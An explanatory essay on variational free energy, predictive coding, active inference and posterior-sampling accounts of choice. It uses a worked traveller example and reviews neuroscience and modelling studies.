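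| 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.36 | 1.27 |

Overshooting also raises F. A traveller who became certain of the bridge would have a higher free energy than one who ignored the radio.

Splitting the joint probability into prior and likelihood gives a second form:

F = KL(q || prior) − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

The first term, *complexity*, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The second measures how badly the belief accounts for the observation. When the traveller's belief moves from 0.4 to 0.7, complexity rises by about 0.18, but the fit improves by about 0.38. If complexity counted double, the best compromise would be a belief of about 0.56. Gershman's chapter derives this sluggish updating from a penalty for changing one's mind, with λ = 1.

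### How it differs from free energy in physics

In physics, free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as moving a piston. It equals the average energy minus the temperature times the entropy, which measures how spread out the system is over its possible states. Variational free energy has the same form if −ln p(o, s) replaces the energy of a state and the temperature is 1.

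Variational free energy resembles thermodynamic free energy in its algebra, but it is not measured in joules, and its value depends on a belief and a model. A fall in F from 1.11 to 0.92 does not imply that the traveller's brain used less sugar. Friston's 2005 abstract nevertheless refers to "the brain's free energy, as defined in statistical physics", and Kenny complains that Friston's early papers often conflate the two quantities and have confused many readers. Friston's 2005 paper adds to the confusion by reversing the sign of F and maximizing it. Kenny sketches how the two quantities could coincide, with a population of neurons losing heat as its activity relaxes towards equilibrium, but calls the idea speculative and does not use it afterwards.

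### From free energy to prediction errors

With two routes, Bayes' rule gives the answer directly, so there is no need to search for the lowest F. For bigger problems, a common method is the *mean-field approximation*, which treats groups of hidden variables as independent and adjusts the belief about one group at a time while holding the others fixed. Kenny shows that these adjustments never increase the divergence between the belief and the posterior. The process can still stop at a local minimum, where no single adjustment helps even though a much better belief exists.

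*Predictive coding* is a proposal for how neurons might do the fitting when beliefs are bell-shaped. The reaching experiment shows how it works. The cursor's sideways shift averages m = 1 cm with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and the flash suggests a shift of o = 2 cm with the same uncertainty. *Precision*, written π, is another name for reliability, 1 divided by the variance, so here both precisions are 4. In the simplest scheme in Friston's paper, the brain keeps only a best guess, φ. Leaving out terms that don't depend on the guess,

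F = ½ × π_flash × (o − φ)² + ½ × π_prior × (φ − m)²

The brackets contain *prediction errors*, the gap between the flash and the guess and the gap between the guess and the prior. To reduce F, the guess should move at a rate proportional to

π_flash × (o − φ) − π_prior × (φ − m)

The guess starts at the prior mean of 1 cm, so the error from the prior is zero and the error from the flash is 1 cm, with a weight of 4. Each step moves the guess by a tenth of the net weighted error, taking it to 1.4 cm, then 1.48, then 1.496. It settles at 1.5 cm, where the two weighted errors cancel. If blur doubles the standard deviation of the flash, its precision drops to 1 and the guess settles at 1.2 cm. The procedure reaches these Bayesian estimates by balancing the two errors, without applying Bayes' rule.

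Perceiving a real scene takes more than one level of guesses. In 1999, Rao and Ballard published a model of the visual cortex in which higher areas send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower areas send back whatever the predictions didn't account for. Friston generalized this. Each level contains representation units, which hold the current guess, and error units, which compare that guess with a prediction from the level above. The errors travel up and change the guess there. Each level's guess thus acts as a prior for the level below, which is how Friston explains where priors come from. Learning happens on a slower timescale, through changes in the strength of connections that reduce the same free energy. *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry* (Shipp, 2024) lists a third class of neuron that such models need, "precision" neurons, which regulate the size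 of the error signals.

This simplest version produces only a best guess. The precisions of the errors represent uncertainty about the world, but nothing represents how sure the brain should be of that guess. Schemes that also give q a width can represent this confidence.

Friston argued that the theory explains why connections between cortical areas run in both directions, why repeated stimuli evoke weaker responses, and why an odd tone in a series of identical ones produces a distinctive electrical response, the *mismatch negativity*. Neuroscientists already knew of these findings in 2005, so explaining them supports the theory less than a successful prediction would have.

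### Whether the cortex sends prediction errors

Bowman, Collins and colleagues argue in *Is Predictive Coding Falsifiable?* that the theory can be refuted even though its predictions, errors and precisions are adjustable. The basic theory requires an expected stimulus to produce little error and therefore little response. A larger response to the more expected stimulus would count against it.

Weaker responses to expected stimuli are not enough to show that the brain predicts them. If a monkey hears A, A, A, B, neurons may respond strongly to B because it violates a prediction, or because the neurons that respond to A have become less responsive through repetition and those that respond to B have not. To separate these explanations, researchers play AAAB many times and then play AAAA. The last A is unexpected, but it is also a repetition, so the neurons that respond to A should still be less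 responsive. B in AAAB is called a *local oddball*, and the final A in AAAA a *global oddball*.

Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos (2025), in *Predictive coding*, reviewed the results, mostly from monkeys and humans. Brain imaging, scalp recordings and measurements of local electrical fields have shown responses to both kinds of oddball across much of the cortex, including early sensory areas, as predictive coding requires. In recordings of neurons' spikes, however, only local oddballs increase firing throughout the cortex. Global oddballs have no detectable effect on average firing in a mid-level auditory area, and neurons in two visual areas, V1 and V4, fired equally for predictable and unpredictable images once researchers controlled for repetition.

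In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, far from the sensory areas, researchers could tell from the pattern of firing whether a global oddball had occurred. Even there, only about 2% of individual neurons responded to global oddballs in one study and 9% in another. The signal disappeared under the anaesthetic propofol, perhaps partly because firing rates fell, while responses to local oddballs in sensory cortex persisted.

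Gabhart and colleagues attribute the disagreement between methods to what each one measures. Imaging and field recordings largely reflect the input to an area, including feedback from higher areas, whereas spikes are the area's output. If sensory cortex passed prediction errors up the hierarchy, they should appear in its spikes. Gabhart and colleagues propose an alternative, *predictive routing*, which has no dedicated error neurons. In this account, higher areas use slow rhythms to damp the sensory pathways they expect to be active, and an unexpected stimulus evokes a strong response because they have not damped its pathway.

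This opinion article argues for a rival theory, and its case can be disputed. The animals in the main studies listened or watched passively, so their brains may have given prediction errors little weight. The counterargument is that attention changes firing in early visual areas by only about 5–23%, too little to create a robust response where there was none. Evidence from mice is a bigger problem for the critics. Suppressing input from the prefrontal cortex abolishes the extra response to a deviant image in mouse V1, and so does blocking one type of inhibitory cell. Gabhart and colleagues accept that particular groups of cells might carry prediction errors, but note that mouse sensory areas also lack a population-wide response to global oddballs. They also acknowledge reports of genuine predictive signals in inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

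Other recent work is about as inconclusive. Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues (2026), in *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, a review by dozens of neuroscientists with differing views, found agreement that feedback and inhibitory cells shape the response to mismatches. Findings conflict on how the hierarchy differs between species and on what each cortical layer does in each sense. Some of the theories they cover place the error in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its input, so recordings of spikes would be a poor test of those theories. *Predictive learning shapes the representational geometry of the human brain* found that each brain region encoded only part of the error signal, which is hard to reconcile with Rao and Ballard's model, in which each level computes its own error independently.

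Barrett and Miller (2026) are more favourable to prediction. They argue from anatomy, recordings and imaging that the brain begins to categorize what it senses through predictive feedback, which shapes sensory signals from the outset. But predictive routing also includes such feedback, so their argument does not establish that errors travel upwards.

In *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify the disagreement by having ten language models score 31 papers. Average support was positive for all the hypotheses they tested, but lower for global than for local oddballs. It was lowest for the hypothesis that prediction errors occur throughout the brain. Some of the papers are theoretical, including Friston's, so the scores partly measure how often scientists endorse the theory. Bastos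 co-wrote both the scoring paper and the case for predictive routing.

The evidence that feedback carries predictions looks fairly good, but the evidence that early sensory cortex sends errors upwards looks poor. This is a problem for predictive coding as a theory of circuits, but less so for the idea that the brain fits beliefs by reducing free energy. Other circuits could do the fitting, and Kenny's mean-field updates don't use error neurons. Still, predictive coding is the most detailed account of how neurons would do the fitting, so without it the idea is much less connected to physiology.

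### Fitting compared with sampling

Kenny considers it reasonable to assume that the brain uses variational methods rather than sampling, given the scale of the problem. Variational fitting can be fast, but the allowed shapes of q limit its accuracy however long it runs. A sampler can in principle get as close to the posterior as anyone likes, if it has time to draw enough samples.

The difference is clearest when a posterior has two peaks. Suppose the cursor shifts about 2 cm to the left on half of all trials and about 2 cm to the right on the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm around each value. Without a flash, someone who has learned this should consider both shifts equally likely. If q has to be a single bell curve, a curve fitted to one cluster has a divergence from the posterior of ln 2, or about 0.69. A wide curve with the same mean and variance as the whole posterior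 has a divergence of about 2.1, because it gives a lot of probability to shifts near zero, which almost never happen. Minimizing free energy therefore produces a confident belief in one cluster and none in the other, and which cluster it is depends on where the fitting started.

A sampler would draw from each cluster about half the time. But the problem comes from the shape of q, not from fitting itself, since a q with two peaks would represent both clusters. The traveller's belief about two routes does not have this problem.

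Körding and Wolpert's volunteers learned a prior with two peaks, but this doesn't show that they could hold a two-peaked belief about a single movement. A clear enough flash leaves only one peak in the posterior, and a bell curve fits such a posterior well.

The approaches also explain variation in behaviour differently. Fitting is deterministic, so the same input and the same starting belief always lead to the same conclusion. Any variation has to come from the senses, the starting belief or the response. A sampler's conclusions vary even if nothing else does, and they vary more when the posterior is wide.

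In the original reaching task, with shifts around 1 cm, this leads to opposite predictions about how blur affects consistency. Suppose the true shift is the same on many trials and only the sensed shift varies, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm for the sharper flash and 1 cm for the blurred one. Someone who fits gives the sharper flash a weight of a half and the blurred flash a weight of only a fifth, so blur reduces the standard deviation of their estimates from 0.25 cm to 0.2 cm. They become slightly more consistent because they rely more on a prior that doesn't change. Someone who acts on a single sample adds the spread of the posterior to this variation, so blur makes them less consistent, raising the total standard deviation from about 0.43 cm to 0.49 cm. Unsteady hands would add variation in both cases, and a sampler who averaged many draws would behave almost like someone who fits.

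Free-energy minimization and sampling are easy to combine. Adding random noise of the right size to the rule for moving the guess φ turns predictive coding into a sampler, called Langevin sampling, because the guess then wanders around the posterior instead of settling at its peak. Alternatively, the brain could fit q first and then draw from it. If the traveller did this, we could not tell from any record of the choices between bridge and tunnel whether the sample came from a fitted distribution or directly from the posterior. We could tell in the case with two clusters of shifts, because someone drawing from a single fitted bell curve would always aim as if the shift were on the same side, unless the fitting started from a different place on different trials.

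## How the free-energy framework explains choice

In the reaching example, people reduced a prediction error by changing their guess about the cursor, but people can also reduce such an error by changing what they sense. In Friston's theory of action, *active inference*, people move to make their sensations match their predictions. Kenny describes how this could work: the brain predicts the bodily sensations that a movement would cause, and reflexes contract the muscles until those sensations arrive. For example, someone reaching for a cup predicts the feeling of an outstretched arm before the arm has moved, and the arm then moves until the prediction is true.

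This explains how people carry out a movement but not how they pick one. Variational free energy measures how well a belief fits an observation, but the traveller who is still at home has not yet observed anything about the journey. Active inference therefore uses a different quantity, the *expected free energy*, to compare *policies* (the sequences of actions under consideration).

### Scoring a policy

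Bayesian decision theory treats beliefs and utilities as separate quantities, while active inference expresses both as probabilities. In addition to a distribution for what a person expects to happen, the model has a second distribution over outcomes, p̃(o), which is high for outcomes the person wants. A traveller might have a p̃ of 0.9 for arriving on time and 0.1 for arriving late. These values measure how strongly the traveller prefers to be on time, not how likely the traveller thinks that is.

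Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, split the expected free energy of a policy into two terms. In the notation used above for free energy,

G(policy) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL(q(s | o) || q(s | policy))]

where E averages over what the person expects to happen under that policy. The preference term, −E[ln p̃(o)], is small when the policy will probably bring about preferred outcomes. If ln p̃(o) is the person's utility, this term is just expected utility with the sign reversed. The other average is the *information gain*, which is how far the person expects the outcome to move their belief about the hidden state. A lower G is better, so a policy scores better the more the person expects to learn from it.

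Suppose the traveller, who believes with probability 0.7 that the bridge is faster than the tunnel, is choosing between the bridge and a train. The bridge will get them there on time only if it is the faster road today. The train is on time on 70% of days, and its delays are pure chance. The preference term is the same for both:

−(0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.76

Driving over the bridge would also reveal which road was faster, an average information gain of 0.61. Taking the train would reveal nothing about the roads. So G is 0.76 − 0.61 = 0.15 for the bridge and 0.76 for the train.

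Someone who maximized the chance of being on time would be indifferent between the bridge and the train. Under active inference, the traveller favours the bridge, even with no use for the information after arriving. The traveller would still favour the bridge if the train were on time on 90% of days, which would give the train a G of 0.33. But if the traveller's p̃ were 0.99 for being on time and 0.01 for being late, this more punctual train would have the lower G, at 0.47 against 0.78 for the bridge. The sharpness of the preferences thus determines how much punctuality the traveller would give up for information, which a modeller has to assume or estimate from behaviour.

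### From scores to a random choice

The next step is to turn the scores into probabilities. As *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) explains, the framework uses expected free energy to set the prior over policies, so that people expect to follow policies with a low G. Choosing then becomes an inference about which policy one is following. In its simplest form,

P(policy) = exp(−γ × G(policy)) / Σ exp(−γ × G(policy′))

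This function is called a *softmax*. The number γ is the *precision* of the policies, which is different from the precision of a sensation. *Polyphonic Intelligence* (2026) writes γ as β and uses it to control how random the selection of policies is. γ has the following effect on the original choice between bridge and train.

| Precision γ | Probability of the bridge | Probability of the train |
|---|---|---|
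| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Fuller versions include habits and past experience. Kenny quotes a textbook formula in which the probability of a policy is the softmax of

ln p(policy) − F(policy) − G(policy)

Here p(policy) can represent habit, and F(policy) measures how badly the policy accounts for what the person has observed so far. With γ = 1 and no relevant observations yet, a habit of taking the train four days out of five lowers the probability that the traveller chooses the bridge from 0.65 to 0.32.

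The F term matters if people have to infer their past actions from their observations. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares simulated agents that know their past actions with agents that have to infer them. Ten agents of each kind learned to find a goal in a T-shaped maze, with up to 64 policies to consider. The agents that knew their actions reached the goal consistently from the 33rd attempt, apart from a few lapses, and the others did so from the 36th. So an agent can infer its own actions and still learn nearly as fast, at least in a very small maze.

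Fitting the beliefs, computing the scores and applying the softmax are all deterministic. Randomness can enter only when the agent turns the resulting probabilities into an action, and the action-unaware paper treats the rule for doing so as a separate component of the agent. If the agent always chooses the most probable policy, the traveller takes the bridge every time. Many models instead draw a policy from the distribution, so a traveller with γ = 1 takes the bridge on about 65% of mornings.

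Choices are therefore samples from a belief about action rather than a belief about the world. Unlike a traveller who samples from the posterior over roads, the active-inference traveller never draws a hypothesis such as "the bridge is faster". Instead, the traveller weights both possibilities, at 0.7 and 0.3, when scoring every policy that depends on them.

The two accounts make different predictions when there is a way to hedge. Suppose a ferry always arrives five minutes late, while the slower of the bridge and the tunnel makes the traveller an hour late. The faster of the two is always better than the ferry, so someone who acts on a single sample will never take the ferry, but an active-inference traveller who hates long delays will often take it. Similarly, someone who treats one sampled hypothesis as certain has no reason to seek information about whether it is true.

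Active inference can also use sampling to work out the probabilities of policies. *Joint modeling of choices and reaction times* (Schwöbel, Marković and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that draws a policy from habit and then evaluates how well it would serve the person's goals. The new policy replaces the current one if it does at least as well, and half the time if it does half as well. The model keeps a count of the policies it visits and stops when their estimated probabilities are certain enough, so harder decisions take longer. In simulations, it reproduced the typical skewed shape of human reaction times and the slowing people show when cues conflict or the task changes. This model again samples policies, and in this work it was not fitted to individual people's choices.

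### How well the models fit people

Maramotti, Parr and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference*, used such a model to study what people do when they try harder. Twenty volunteers did a Stroop task, in which colour words appear in matching or clashing colours. In some blocks they reported the word, and in others they reported its colour, which is harder because reading is habitual. They did half of the 384 trials "with maximum exertion" and half "as relaxed as possible".

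The model has two policies, reporting the word and reporting the colour. It averages over them to predict the next button press, raises each button's probability to the power λ, rescales the results to add up to 1, and draws a button. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 if λ is 2, and 0.67 and 0.33 if λ is ½. Choices in Maramotti and colleagues' model therefore vary both because they are drawn at random and because λ, which controls how erratic the draws are, can itself change, for example with distraction. Response times grow with the spread of the distribution, so someone who gives two buttons equal probability should take about twice as long as someone who is certain.

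When people tried harder, they responded faster and made fewer errors on the hardest trials. When they had to report clashing colours, their average response time was 717 milliseconds instead of 859, and their accuracy was 95.7% instead of 94.0%. Effort could have strengthened the preference for being correct, weakened the reading habit, or both. A model in which both changed had a posterior probability of 65%, and one in which only the preference changed had 35%. The evidence was therefore strong for a change in preference but not for a change in habit.

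Maramotti and colleagues' approach is a useful way to estimate a model's parameters, but it is a weak test of active inference. They compared four versions of the same model and none from a rival theory. They did not vary rewards to check that the preference parameter measures motivation, and the parameter did not correlate with how much effort people said they had made. The model also assumes that choices are random draws, so a good fit can't establish that they are.

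Other researchers have compared active inference with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how valuable each action is. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, had 25 people collect apples over 120 trials. A safe path always gave 6 apples, while a risky path gave between 0 and 12, depending on a hidden context that changed at random. On some trials people could give a ranger one apple to reveal the context. An active-inference model fitted their choices better than two basic reinforcement-learning models, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

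Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to active inference capturing people's wish to explore, since participants strongly preferred to ask the ranger. But asking also increased the number of apples they could expect. The risky path gave 9.6 apples on average in the good context and 2.4 in the bad one. Without asking, both paths averaged 6. Someone who knew these averages and asked could take the better path each time, for an average of 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after giving up one apple to ask. A planner who cared only about apples would therefore ask too. The participants' behaviour is evidence against people acting on a single sample of the context, but it can be explained without a separate desire for information.

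The apple experiment would have been a fairer test if it had included a rival model with a bonus for gaining information. Standard reinforcement learning has no built-in drive to explore, as *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* notes, so modellers have to add one. The rival models had parameters for learning rate, randomness and, in one case, prior beliefs, but none for such a bonus.

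*Computational Mechanisms of Learning and Forgetting Differentiate Affective and Substance Use Disorders* (Hakimi, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader comparison, with 443 participants, most of whom had depression or a substance use disorder. In each of 20 rounds, participants learned by trial and error which of three options paid off most often. The researchers compared eight active-inference models with seven reinforcement-learning models, and an active-inference model clearly performed best. It predicted 67% of choices, compared with 33% for guessing. In this model, people learn at different rates from wins and losses, forget what they have learned, and choose more randomly after unexpected losses. None of these features is unique to active inference, so they may explain the result as much as expected free energy does.

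On this evidence, active-inference models fit some human choices better than the reinforcement-learning models researchers have compared them with, but it isn't clear that they would fit better than equally elaborate ones. These comparisons provide little evidence for or against the sampling hypothesis, because reinforcement-learning models commonly also use a softmax to turn the scores of options into choice probabilities. The theories differ mainly in what goes into those scores.

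Flexibility is a problem here too. Zhang and colleagues point out that, by the complete class theorem, for any behaviour there is some set of priors that makes it look like ideal Bayesian decision making. They present this as a strength, because the priors characterize the person. Particular models can still fail to fit behaviour. *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles* simulated the choices of two reinforcement learners, and none of its active-inference models fitted them well.

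### Where expected free energy comes from

Supporters often present expected free energy as a consequence of minimizing free energy. According to the usual argument, living things minimize free energy, so the only consistent belief they can have about their own future actions is that those actions will minimize it too. Living things don't know what they will observe, so they have to average over possible observations.

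Millidge and colleagues object that expected free energy is not simply the free energy of the future. Their own extension of variational free energy, the *free energy of the future*, differs from it in one place:

Free energy of the future = E[ln q(s | o) − ln p̃(o, s)]

Expected free energy = E[ln q(s | policy) − ln p̃(o, s)]

The free energy of the future uses the belief the person will have after seeing the outcome, while expected free energy uses the belief they have before seeing it. Expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain, which acts as a bonus for learning. In the traveller's case, the free energy of the future is 0.76 for both the bridge and the train, so the bridge's whole advantage comes from the bonus. This undermines a main attraction of the theory, which was that curiosity would follow from minimizing free energy without anyone adding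 it.

Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because it can be split so that information gain appears as a cost, much like the complexity term in variational free energy. This seems too strong as a general claim, because the other term in the split can offset that cost, and in the traveller's case it offsets it exactly. Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the divergence between the future a person predicts and the future they desire, which has the same bonus for information and a clearer rationale.

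Kenny raises a different objection. The usual derivation relies on two approximations that, if both held exactly, would make future observations statistically independent of the hidden states. The observations would then carry no information about those states, so the information gain that the derivation is meant to produce would be zero. Kenny instead treats future states and observations as further hidden variables and fits beliefs about them by minimizing a single divergence. Mean-field updates can minimize this divergence, but expected free energy would need a different algorithm.

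*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) tried to reconcile the several formulas for expected free energy. In one setting, all the formulas follow from a common definition, but nobody had justified that definition, and the setting restricts which preferences agents can have about what they observe. In another setting, there is a justification, but it covers only two of the formulas.

The objections weaken the claim that people must choose as if they minimized G because they are living things. A modeller can still use G as a score without deriving it from anything. Whether people do choose this way is an empirical question, and the experiments on apples and bandits provide direct evidence on it.

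### Whether the free-energy principle can be tested

That claim rests on the *free-energy principle*, which is much more general than any model of choice. Friston doesn't regard it as a testable hypothesis. In a 2018 interview, he compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics, which nobody can falsify. People can only ask whether a given system conforms to it. Predictive coding and the Bayesian brain, by contrast, are hypotheses that evidence may or may not support. On this view, the success of the Stroop task model is not evidence for the principle, just as its failure would not have been evidence against it.

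No experiment can refute the free-energy principle, but its mathematics could still be faulty, or it could apply to fewer things than its supporters think. Most of the criticism has been of this kind, and much of it concerns *Markov blankets*. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Given the state of the blanket, the inside carries no further information about the outside. For an animal, the blanket might consist of the states of its sense organs and muscles. According to the principle, a system that persists behind such a blanket behaves as if its internal states were inferring what lies outside.

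Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), object that Markov blankets began as a tool for analysing statistical models. A blanket in a model depends on which variables the modeller included, so treating it as a real boundary around an organism requires further philosophical assumptions. One could reply that the blanket was only ever part of a scientist's description. The mathematics would still hold, but having a blanket would no longer be grounds for concluding that an organism has a mind that really makes inferences.

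In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai showed that different papers define the Markov blanket in ways that are not equivalent, and gave counterexamples to a central mathematical result in the original argument. Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied the same year that the critique concerned an early formulation. They used the critique to clarify which parts of a system may influence which, and when the system's inference is exact or only approximate.

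In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the principle's assumptions in linear systems with random noise, which are about the simplest systems where those assumptions could hold. They found that the necessary Markov blankets exist only for a narrow range of parameter settings, which require a symmetry between perception and action that would be unusual in a living thing. They also found that a key step in the argument wrongly equates the change in a system's average state with the average change in its states.

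Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept these results but deny that they undermine the principle. They argue that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret how surprise and variational free energy are related, in particular where each reaches its minimum. Another reply, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), works out when a system in which each part directly influences only some of the others will have a Markov blanket, if its long-run distribution is bell-shaped. It also concedes that such systems don't always have one. The principle therefore seems to apply to systems that meet particular conditions, and anyone who applies it to a brain should show that the brain meets them.

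In the best-known experiment supporting the free-energy principle, *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Isomura, Kotani and colleagues grew networks of rat cortical neurons on electrodes and stimulated them with patterns that mixed two hidden sources. With repeated stimulation, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other. The researchers fitted a model to early recordings and used it to predict how responses and connections would later change, and the changes reduced variational free energy as predicted. Drugs that made the network more or less excitable disrupted the separation of the sources, which the researchers interpreted as a change in the network's prior.

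Predicting later learning from early data is a more demanding test than fitting a finished data set, but it tests one model of how neurons learn. Isomura and colleagues had constructed that model so that its learning rule also minimizes free energy, and the same rule would have given the same predictions without any reference to free energy. The experiment also didn't involve choice. The neurons could not affect which stimuli came next, so there were no preferred outcomes, no information seeking and no comparison of policies.

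## Deciding by drawing samples from the posterior

Active inference puts the random draw at the end of a decision, while the sampling hypothesis puts it at the start. The traveller first imagines one or a few ways the roads might be this morning, each drawn at random from the posterior, and then does what would be best if those were the only possibilities.

When exactly one option is right, the rule has two steps:

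1. Draw k samples from the posterior.
2. Take the option that is right in the most samples, choosing at random if there is a tie.

Suppose again that the posterior probability that the bridge is faster is 0.7. With one sample, the traveller takes the bridge on 70% of mornings, which is posterior matching. A second sample changes nothing. Two samples both favour the bridge 49% of the time and disagree 42% of the time, and tossing a coin over the disagreements brings the total back to 70%. With three samples, the chance of a majority for the bridge is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. For any odd k it is

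q = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

where p is the posterior probability of the bridge and C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j samples out of k. If the bridge really is faster on 70% of such mornings, the traveller takes the faster road with probability

accuracy = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

| Samples | Takes the bridge | Takes the faster road |
|---|---|---|
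| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| 11 | 92% | 67% |
| 25 | 98% | 69% |
| Maximizing | 100% | 70% |

Counting samples doesn't account for how bad each mistake is. In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, Icard gives a more general rule, which is to add up each option's utility across the samples and take the option with the largest total. Suppose, as before, that wrongly taking the bridge loses 30 minutes but wrongly taking the tunnel loses only 10, so a maximizer takes the tunnel. A traveller with one sample still takes the bridge on 70% of mornings, because one route is faster in a single imagined morning and there is no trade-off. With three samples, the traveller takes the bridge only if all three favour it, which happens on 34% of mornings.

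### Other rules that lead to the same choices

A traveller could take the bridge on 70% of mornings without drawing any samples. Suppose the traveller always tries to take the more probable road but misjudges the odds each morning. The true log odds are

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

or about 0.85 when p is 0.7. The traveller perceives L + ε, where ε is random noise, and takes the bridge whenever this is above zero. Let ε follow the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve for which the chance of a value above −L is 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). Since e^(−L) is (1 − p)/p, this chance is

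1 / (1 + (1 − p)/p) = p

So this traveller takes the bridge exactly as often as one who acts on a single sample, for every value of p. An experimenter can't tell the two apart by varying the evidence and recording how often people choose each option.

Other amounts of noise don't help. Halving the noise changes the probability of taking the bridge to

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

which is 84% when p is 0.7. Vul and colleagues consider a sampler who keeps drawing until one option leads by a fixed number of samples. If the required lead is two, the formula is the same. A softmax rule that squares each posterior probability and rescales the results also gives this formula. The rule with a fixed three samples gives a slightly different curve, but a softmax with a suitable exponent stays within one percentage point of it.

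The equivalence extends to choices with more than two options. Eberhardt and Danks (2011), in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, discuss a result by the economist Daniel McFadden about people who all maximize but differ slightly in how they value the options. If the differences follow a particular distribution, the group's choices follow a softmax. Eberhardt and Danks write that it is unknown whether any plausible distribution would make the choices match the posterior exactly. McFadden's distribution does so if the differences are added to the logarithm of the posterior, because the softmax then turns each logarithm back into a probability. A group can therefore match the posterior even if each member would give the same answer every time.

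Icard prefers sampling to softmax as an explanation because a brain that literally used a softmax would first have to compute the probabilities perfectly. This is a fair objection to softmax as a mechanism, but it is weaker against noisy maximizing, because the noise can arise while the brain is estimating the probabilities.

Choices can distinguish the rules when one option is a hedge, like the ferry that a one-sample traveller never takes. In another of Icard's examples, drawing more samples doesn't change this. Suppose the bridge and the tunnel are equally likely to be faster. The faster one saves 20 minutes and the other saves nothing, while a ferry always saves 9 minutes. In any set of samples, at least half favour one of the roads, so that road saves at least 10 minutes on average across the samples. A sampler therefore never takes the ferry, however many samples they draw. Under a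 softmax in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its expected saving, the traveller takes the ferry 31% of the time. A maximizer with noisy estimates of the savings would also take it sometimes.

Posterior matching also differs from the older finding of probability matching. When one of two levers gives a reward on 70% of trials and the other on 30%, people often choose the better lever about 70% of the time. They have seen how often each lever gives a reward, so they don't need to infer anything from a prior and a likelihood. They could match by choosing whichever lever gave a reward last time, which requires no beliefs about probabilities. Posterior matching is a bolder claim because it concerns probabilities that people have to work out, often for hypotheses they have never seen confirmed.

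Finally, the traveller might recall one past morning with a similar traffic report and take the road that was faster then. This traveller samples from memory, so their choices follow the remembered frequencies, which can differ from the posterior, especially if they remember only three such mornings. Unlike sampling from memory, sampling from a generative model can produce situations the traveller has never experienced.

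*Sampling Data, Beliefs, and Actions* (Brockbank, Holdaway and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three things that psychologists mean by sampling. Someone choosing an outfit for a party might ask a few friends whether they are going (sampling data), imagine a few kinds of party (sampling beliefs), and consider a few outfits (sampling actions). The sampling hypothesis concerns the sampling of beliefs.

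### Why a few samples can be enough

Vul and colleagues argue that one sample can be enough for the traveller's decision, although statisticians often draw hundreds or thousands to approximate a posterior. The traveller only needs to choose a road, not to know the probability accurately. If the probability p that a given road is right is close to 0.5, even a perfect maximizer does little better than chance, so more samples would hardly help. If p is close to 1, the first sample will almost certainly favour the right road. When p is at least 0.5, using one sample instead of maximizing lowers the chance of choosing correctly by (2p − 1) × (1 − p). This loss is largest at p = 0.75, where it is 12.5 percentage points.

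People don't know in advance how difficult a choice will be, so Vul and colleagues average over all values of p, treating them as equally likely. Guessing is then right half the time, acting on one sample two thirds of the time, and maximizing three quarters of the time. For odd k, the average accuracy works out as

3/4 − 1 / (4 × (k + 2))

Three samples give 0.70 and five give about 0.71. The first sample provides two thirds of everything there is to gain over guessing.

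Samples also take time that people could spend on further decisions. Let r be the time it takes to act and get to the next decision, divided by the time it takes to draw a sample. With k samples, each decision takes r + k units of time, so a person should choose k to maximize

average payoff per decision / (r + k)

Suppose first that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. The average reward per decision is then 1/3 with one sample and 0.4 with three. One sample gives the higher rate of reward until r reaches 9, close to the 10 that Vul and colleagues report.

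If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing can be the better strategy. Someone with 100 seconds, who needs one second to act and another to draw a sample, could make 100 guesses and expect 50 right answers. Drawing one sample each time would leave time for only 50 decisions, so even perfect accuracy would do no better. Vul and colleagues write that sampling becomes worthwhile once r, the time to act divided by the time to draw a sample, is 2 or more. Their formula gives 3 when all values of p are equally likely, though the discrepancy makes little difference to their argument. In the time it takes to draw one sample, guessing yields 0.5/r right answers on average and deciding from one sample yields (2/3)/(r + 1), and these are equal at r = 3. Above that, one sample remains the best choice until r reaches 39.

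The value of r matters much more. Vul and colleagues think a value near 10 is reasonable for experiments, because a trial typically lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds, but they acknowledge that this is speculation. When r is larger and gains and losses are equal in size, the best number of samples is roughly √(r − 1) − 1. If r is 100, the best number is nine, and someone who draws only one sample earns about a fifth less.

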